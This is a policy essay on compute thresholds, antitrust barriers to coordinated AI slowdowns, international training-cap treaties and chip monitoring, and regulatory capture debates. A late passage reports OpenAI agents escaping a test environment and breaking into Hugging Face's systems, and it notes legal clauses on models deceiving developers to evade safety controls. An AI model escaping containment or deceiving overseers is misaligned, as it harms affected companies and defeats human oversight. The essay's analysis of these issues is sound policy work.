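Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy datasets after prices fall, and copy methods that others have already proved. If the American leaders slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, so the assumption that the rival learns nothing is too pessimistic for the covered companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. It concludes that the United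 States would lose some of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing or automated research. That conclusion depends heavily on estimates of how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, for which there is little evidence.

A badly drafted waiting period could instead help a rival that the law does not cover. If Anthropic sold a new model during its 90-day wait, the rival could use that model for its own research while Anthropic could not. Delaying the release as well would close this gap, but Anthropic would lose sales. It would lose fewer sales if only other frontier developers were banned from using the model, but it would have to know who its customers were.

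### Checking a rival, and competition law

Outsiders have almost no way to check the promises made so far. As the blog Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. The blog still argues that Anthropic moved something, because its prospectus of October 26 disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

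Embedded evaluators could inspect records showing which computing jobs used a new model, and ask staff about them. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, but Tech Trenches reports that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A rival deciding whether to wait would at least need to know that an evaluator had seen the job records, even if the rival never saw them itself.

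To check compliance with a limit on loss, an evaluator would need the base model from before reinforcement learning and test texts that the developer had never seen. If a developer close to the limit had seen the texts, it could keep similar text out of its training data, making its model do worse on the test than its general ability would suggest. Kaplan expects that making loss a target would encourage this kind of manipulation.

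Even companies that trusted each other might break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to delay better products may well be one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust.

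The carmakers held back technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. A court might not accept that difference as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint on trade by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

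Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could adopt "individually", which would carry less antitrust risk than a pact. But if a company publicly offers to stop at 0.70 if its rivals do the same, and they accept, a court could well see an agreement. The White House Accord does not solve this problem, because a president's approval of a private arrangement does not by itself exempt it from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements, if they meet its conditions. A statute like the one Amodei proposes would not depend on an agreement between competitors, because each company would be obeying the law. American antitrust law also generally lets rivals lobby together for such a statute.

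## The case for one cap on every developer and state

Developers not covered by a shared limit may keep training, and as methods improve they need less compute to catch up. Some researchers therefore want an international agreement that caps training for every developer in every country.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that warns about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all intellectual tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) opens by claiming that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China joined,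 developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

Scher and colleagues' case for leaving nobody out depends on how dangerous a single violation would be. If one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, the cap has to hold everywhere. If AI causes harm more gradually, a few holdouts would matter less, because a cap on most of the world's computing would still prevent much of the harm. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they do not try to fully prove that a single violation could kill everyone. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

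### Four proposals and their numbers

Three other proposals would ban the largest training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". The other two are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in all four.

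| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s; ban above 10^19 |
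| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s; ban above 10^20 |

The first row matches the draft treaty. The second is less certain, because Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny. But Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so he should know whether his co-authors meant 10^25 as a ban. The figures for Miotti and Aguirre come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

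At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.1 million and a run of 10^27 about $1.1 billion. The lowest cap would therefore stop many start-ups and some universities, while the highest would directly affect only the richest companies and governments.

Under the Scher draft, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train below 10^22 without approval. The treaty's technical body could exempt runs, even above 10^24, for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

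The separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. Anyone could keep using Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but a single run of further training could add only about 0.3 percent to the computing Meta used to train it, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. The draft limits each run separately, so someone could try to get around the limit with several runs in a row, but inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22.

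### Why the bans differ by a factor of a thousand

Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban slightly below the compute used to train strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. They would have preferred to limit abilities, but nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows how much training is dangerous. They chose a number that seems safe with current methods and leaves a margin for those methods to improve before a treaty takes effect.

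A ban at 10^27 would affect developers much later. That limit is ten times the threshold in the American state laws, and more than ten times the computing behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The thousandfold gap is largely the difference between stopping AI roughly where it stood in 2025 and letting licensed companies go much further.

The lower ban would also stay effective for longer as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10^27 operations now would take 10^24 in a little over six years. If the limits stayed fixed, the lower ban would block such a model for about six years longer than the higher one.

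Scher and colleagues doubt that any fixed cap would be enough, so they would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. They consider restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but argue that without them people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 such researchers. But a new method might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and they admit that such small projects would be harder to detect.

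### Limits on speed and cluster size

A ban on total operations is hard to check because an inspector has to know everything a group of chips has done. Counting the chips in a building is easier. Large clusters also leave little time to react. 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues would therefore require every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a facility that inspectors monitor.

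At 40 percent use, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, so the time they need to reach each limit is:

10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or five years

Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their owner could secretly pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 percent utilization and less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform about twice as fast. Their treaty would count each of those faster operations in full, so a violator could break the legal limit in two years.

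Ten such clusters linked over the internet could cut the five years to six months, if linking them caused no slowdown. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it would ban research on training across scattered sites. Inspectors would still have to find out that the clusters were connected.

Miotti's and Aguirre's speed limits are much higher. About 100 H100s can run at 10^17 FLOP/s, and about 100,000 can run at 10^20. At 40 percent use, a cluster at Miotti's upper limit would take nearly eight years to reach 10^27 operations, so a developer would usually reach the speed limit first. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would take nine and a half months, so a developer could plausibly reach either limit.

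### Who could change the numbers

The Scher draft would bind everyone but give two countries control of the limits. A technical body would test models trained within the rules and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could veto those changes. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

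Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both countries to agree would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it would also make the limits hard to tighten. If a new method made runs of 10^24 operations dangerous, either country could block a lower limit. Other members could only recommend amendments, unless the Council let them join it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regularly convening a panel of experts to revise the cap, and letting regulators act quickly on its advice. The panel would use broad tests of ability. If the cap were 10^25 operations and a new model trained with only 4 × 10^24 matched the best earlier models trained with 10^25, the panel could lower the cap to 4 × 10^24, or further to allow for errors in the tests. Koopmanschap and Barten do not compare how the proposals would be governed, so they give no revision rules for Miotti's or Aguirre's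 limits.

### States that stay outside

An agreement meant to cover everyone has to deal with countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to draw in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Members could buy AI chips under supervision but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although members could stop this too.

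If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Under the draft, members would regard these attacks as self-defence, not aggression. A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this and might retaliate. The threat is also much less credible against a nuclear power than against a small state. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would accept such risks once they understood the danger of superintelligence, so the plan again depends on how certain leaders are that it would be catastrophic.

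A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that these terms might fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

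Koopmanschap and Barten find export controls on AI chips in the Scher and Al Ramiah proposals but not in Miotti's or Aguirre's. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals both include licences, a register of chip locations and switches to turn chips off remotely. These measures work best on chips whose owners the system already covers.

### Finding hidden chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow most new ones from the factory. Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but identified data centres holding only 15 percent of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites, and governments could search more thoroughly. Koopmanschap and Barten still think about a million chips could remain unaccounted for.

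The lower the cap, the smaller the hidden site that could break it. The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to reach each ban's threshold in one year at 40 percent utilization. The last column applies Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on sites of roughly that size.

| Ban | H100s needed | How the site would look from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
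| 10^25 FLOP | About 800 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 80,000 | Large cooling plant and power supply, usually visible to satellites |

Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more if the owners do not hide them. In the one satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly what a site with 10,000 H100s uses, but missed all four smaller ones. Concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even the bans with the highest thresholds are not certain to hold.

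Scher and colleagues would add other methods to satellite searches, such as checking sales records and protecting informants. A low ban also leaves some room for detection to fail. A secret model trained with 2025 methods and just over 10^24 operations would be no stronger than many existing ones, so missing a container of 80 chips would not immediately be disastrous. Missing one would matter much more if the ban on research failed and 80 chips became enough to train something new.

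Their timetable also leaves a gap. The treaty text gives members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years. That is long enough for a hidden cluster of 80 chips to reach the banned amount of compute.

Inspectors would also have to check what the known chips were doing. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods for governing AI and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. For example, a meter built into each chip to count operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors and cameras on site, and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. This could work without new hardware, but it might shut down many chips doing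 permitted work.

Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that harmless uses of AI are hard to tell from dangerous ones. With 2025 methods, inspectors could at least tell training from ordinary use, because training requires much faster connections between chips. A data centre with slower cables could answer users' questions but not train a large model.

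The agreement would be much weaker if existing models could do a large share of AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. METR's later estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, partly with AI's help, weakens that assumption. Scher and colleagues agree that more capable models would require controls on how people use AI, which would be more intrusive, and they give this as a reason to stop soon.

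### What people would give up

Stopping at 10^24 operations would give up any benefits larger models could bring. A better general-purpose model might speed up medical research, and a cap would delay that even if the model were safe. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with harm to industry and the end of America's lead in AI. They try to limit the damage by letting people keep using existing models and by encouraging specialised systems. These concessions would preserve many current benefits but could not replace discoveries that depend on stronger general models.

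The low ban would also cover new versions of models that people already use widely. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of the developers had published their models' parameters, so nobody could recall every copy. The treaty would therefore leave existing copies alone and limit further training, which would give companies with older models an odd advantage. A company could keep selling an old model trained with 10^26 operations, while a newcomer could not train a rival with 2 × 10^24.

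Governments could also misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues propose shared control and public explanations as safeguards, and argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is many decades away, people would live under the controls long before the danger was near.

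Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. They suggest that the United States and China start with joint declarations and limited information sharing. The two countries would then notify each other before training runs above an agreed size, and negotiate a ban only after that. During those early stages, the compute numbers would serve only as thresholds that trigger notification.

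## The objection that scoped rules spread too far or protect incumbents

A worldwide cap would bind developers of every size, whereas supporters of the narrower American rules promise that small companies will stay exempt. Some critics expect a fixed threshold that covers a few very large companies today to cover ordinary companies later. Critics also accuse the largest developers of helping to write rules that suit them and make it harder for others to join the leading group. They often make both claims together, but the remedies differ. Raising the threshold over time would keep ordinary companies exempt but would do little about rules that favour the largest developers.

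### Will a line at 10^25 reach ordinary companies?

In the October 2026 post quoted by 24/7 Wall St., David Sacks asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

If compute were the only test, he would have a good case. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, which many start-ups can already raise. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost less than $2 million in five years.

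But if the draft keeps the formula in Anthropic's June framework, a developer above the compute threshold has duties only if it also passes the $500 million revenue test or the $1 billion research test. The Next Web expected this formula to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta in its June article *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

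The revenue test keeps a growing start-up out for a limited time. If its AI revenue grows by the same factor every year, that time is:

years until it passes the test = ln($500 million ÷ revenue now) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| AI revenue now | Growing 50% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| $20 million | 7.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
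| $100 million | 4.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |

The framework would adjust the threshold for inflation, but at 3 percent annual inflation the adjustment would add less than a year to any of these figures. A well-funded laboratory could meet the spending test sooner.

The bill could therefore cover a very successful start-up within a few years, though by then the start-up would be a large company. It would also need a model of its own above the compute threshold.

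The difficult case is a company that fine-tunes an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than 10^25 operations to train. If the bill counted Meta's training compute toward that company's total, it could cover many software firms once their AI revenue passed $500 million. Congress could prevent this by counting only the compute a developer uses for its own training.

Sacks has a better point about how hard the thresholds would be to change. Anthropic's framework calls for a yearly review of the coverage criteria. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, described rulemaking in the draft as "almost nonexistent". If that includes the coverage criteria, only Congress could raise the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it lets an official raise its thresholds.

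Sacks's objection is also stronger against rules that have no financial test, such as the EU's threshold, the basic duties in SB 53 and the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $112 million today would cost about $19 million in five years and $3 million in ten. Fairly ordinary firms might then have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those American duties are light, but a firm above the EU's threshold would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

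### How rules could favour the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. In October 2025, Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups.

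In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where American drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait for testing and approval while China moved ahead, and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture".

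A queue could favour large companies even if everyone waited equally long, because an established company can keep selling older models to existing customers while a company with one product has nothing new to sell. This criticism applies more to the compulsory testing in Amodei's essays than to the AEGIS draft, under which the government would have to persuade a judge to stop a release.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, criticised Amodei's second essay on similar grounds in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that when rules apply only to laboratories that can afford many lawyers, those laboratories will write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. The danger from such officials would remain even if the rules favoured no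 company.

Le Pogam's point about lawyers matters most for companies close to a threshold. Suppose the full set of duties costs $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02 percent for one earning $50 billion, while a company earning $499 million pays nothing. The exemption protects small firms, but the duties take the largest share of revenue from firms that have just grown large enough to challenge the leaders.

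Even so, $10 million would hardly stop a fast-growing company. If its revenue doubles every year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue adds another $10 million to that figure in about ten days. Training a competitive model costs far more than $10 million. Long waits for approval would be a more serious obstacle.

Leading developers also have an advantage because the laws largely require what they already do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A newcomer would have to develop those practices from scratch. Large developers can also influence bills early. Semafor reported that frontier laboratories were giving congressional staff feedback on an unpublished Senate draft, though advocacy groups were too.

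### What exemptions do for start-ups

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", The Decoder reports. An exempt start-up can even gain a small advantage until it crosses the threshold, because its larger rivals have to pay for audits and may have to wait before releasing a model.

Anthropic's choice of a 10^25 threshold would be odd if the company mainly wanted to exempt itself. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, so the states' threshold of 10^26 would exempt most of them from duties that apply to individual models. A rival with larger models would gain less from the higher threshold. But Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models, so the lower threshold may add little to its work.

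The lobbying record also makes it doubtful that concern for start-ups explains all the opposition. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other opponents of SB 1047 warned in 2024 that its liability rules would stifle "Little Tech". When SB 53 dropped those rules and focused on large developers, opponents complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

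Those complaints may be fair, but they apply at least as much to large companies. Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network later also opposed the Illinois act, although Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that the act covers only the largest developers.

Investors have money at stake, as Anthropic does. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that founders and funders at an October 2026 event said the government's hands-off approach would raise profits at companies building AI for defence and security.

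### The complaint that the rules require too little

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is also suspicious of rules that large developers write, but it wants stricter regulation. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. Under SB 53, for example, each large developer writes its own safety framework. ARI says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its commitments in the past two years.

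ARI wants the government to set binding standards, with developers giving advice. Models would have to pass tests before release. Government staff would do the independent checking at first, because no private market of qualified auditors exists yet. Congress could override state laws only in a narrow area, and only if the federal law met these conditions.

The AEGIS draft is far from this. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

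A judge asked to block a model would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

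These critics also suspect Anthropic of serving its own interests, but their account is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. An audit requirement too weak to restrain the leaders is unlikely to cost enough to keep rivals out, since newcomers could also afford audits that are cheap and easy to pass. Large developers would benefit more clearly from overriding stricter state laws, because most of those laws' duties fall on them.

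Some legislators have since proposed more demanding rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November that includes a federal floor for AI legislation and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The same week, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

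### Evidence of capture or sincerity

A company can sincerely fear its technology and still profit from the rules it proposes. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincerely worried. He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that the employees are sincere but calls the company hypocritical because it benefits from framing safety as a problem.

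A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements are. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays several that Amodei listed in reply to Calvin, including support for SB 53 and export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the delayed release of Mythos. Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices. Amodei concedes that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one, and export controls, for example, do hold back Chinese competitors.

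Calvin's own list included the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. He also objected that, alongside its own safety policy, the company had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

Anthropic's leaked bill is especially useful evidence because the company did not write it for the public, and on balance it counts against the company. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only if the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in the company's own framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, objected that the bill would override state law despite being weaker than the framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

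After the June order against two of Anthropic's models, fear of the executive branch could also explain the draft. Bullock notes that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse broad rulemaking and shutdown powers. This fear would explain why the draft makes it so hard to block a model. It explains less well why the draft lets evaluators certify themselves, although a hostile administration could perhaps abuse licensing too.

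Large developers are divided over these rules, which suggests that the rules don't protect them as a group. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly before it passed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois act, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objects to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supports.

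The AI industry's political money is divided too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz fund Leading the Future, a network that has spent more than $1 million against Bores. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million, which Zvi describes as a retreat from its anti-regulation spending.

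This division is evidence against capture by the whole industry, but a single company could still seek rules that favor it over its rivals. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase is consistent with either explanation.

Evidence about the laws' effects would test the claim that they create barriers to entry, without judging motives. If the duties are a serious barrier, companies nearing $500 million in revenue would likely delay growth, avoid training large models or sell themselves to bigger rivals. New York's register will show which new companies join the large class after January 2027, but the cost of training, rather than the law, could explain a short list. Transformer infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements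 of the Illinois act that they do not expect compliance to be onerous. Both already have legal and safety staff, so their endorsements are weak evidence of the cost to a company that would have to hire such staff.

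## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

A compute threshold is useful only if the most capable models are among those that took the most computing to train. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to IT之家, some took far fewer, and some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier.

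### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish said people outside Anthropic generally overestimate how much computing goes into Claude. He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. He expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers computing essential to AI development but wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

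Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. His claim about efficiency is more credible because he supports a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic had issued a prospectus in October, and claims of greater efficiency than rivals appeal to investors.

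He gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be below 10^26 if Anthropic counts only pretraining, but above it under SB 53, which counts both. "Most" could also include several small models for each large one. Jared Kaplan published the same claim on the same day, but he is Anthropic's chief science officer, so his claim is not independent confirmation.

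An earlier statement from Anthropic is consistent with this claim. In early 2025, according to a note on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the rental price used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, $30 million buys about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but if McCandlish is right, most of the models it released in 2026 still did not reach the 10^26 threshold.

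### Whether SB 53 still covers Anthropic

A company falls under SB 53 if it trains even one model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases that model, but McCandlish's statement concerned only released models.

Anthropic probably has such a model. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that training Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations, assuming Anthropic used the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed. This is a guess based on what the company's hardware could do, and McCandlish says outsiders tend to guess too high. But the estimate would have to be more than ten times too high for Mythos to fall below California's line. Anthropic has also published a "frontier compliance framework", which suggests it considers itself covered.

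If so, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework, but it would not need a transparency report for a new Claude model below the compute threshold, even if that model were the most capable in the world.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules.

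The type of harm may have mattered as much as the compute total. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that a developer must report a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. A break-in at a software company will seldom injure anyone, so a lower compute threshold would not by itself have made the loss of control reportable. A lower threshold could have mattered under a different clause, which requires a report when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Laboratories usually keep their compute totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models in the attack were below the existing threshold.

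California may remove the injury condition. According to the podcast host Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, recommendations the state published in November would require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. They would have to file most reports within two days instead of 15.

### Training after pretraining

A model can be strong for its total training compute because of how the developer divided that compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is especially useful where a program can check the answer, such as by running tests on code. When developers first used it heavily, a fairly small amount of compute produced large gains. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models also showed this, with scores rising steeply while pretraining loss hardly changed.

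Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither total. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pretraining run. GPT-5 followed in August and did better on most tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller base model and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A legal threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

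Epoch expected the order to reverse again with GPT-6, partly because reinforcement learning can grow this much without adding much to total compute only while it is a small share of the total. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^24 of reinforcement learning. If the next model uses the same pretraining and ten times as much reinforcement learning, the total rises by only 18 percent, to 6 × 10^25. Another tenfold increase brings the total to 1.5 × 10^26. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so it would cover the third model, but a rule with the same threshold that counted only pretraining would cover none of them.

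### Computing spent on answers

A finished model can also do better if it spends more computing on each question, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2 percent of its attempts has an 87 percent chance of finding one in 100 attempts. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, all 100 attempts take about 4 × 10^17 operations, none of which add to its training compute. One H100 could do them in about 13 minutes at half its peak speed, for 45 cents. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, so the real cost might be several dollars.

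The user also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. This is often easy in hacking, because the hacker can see whether the attack worked. But someone who asks for 100 recipes for a virus cannot tell which is right without laboratory work. Attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons, so the formula overstates the gain. For both reasons, compute thresholds probably miss more of the danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

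*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order do not mention inference, the computing a model uses to answer. SB 53's definition is also limited to training. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference. The hundredfold difference is an illustration, and the gain will vary greatly by task. Software around the model, such as tools and lasting memory, can increase the gain.

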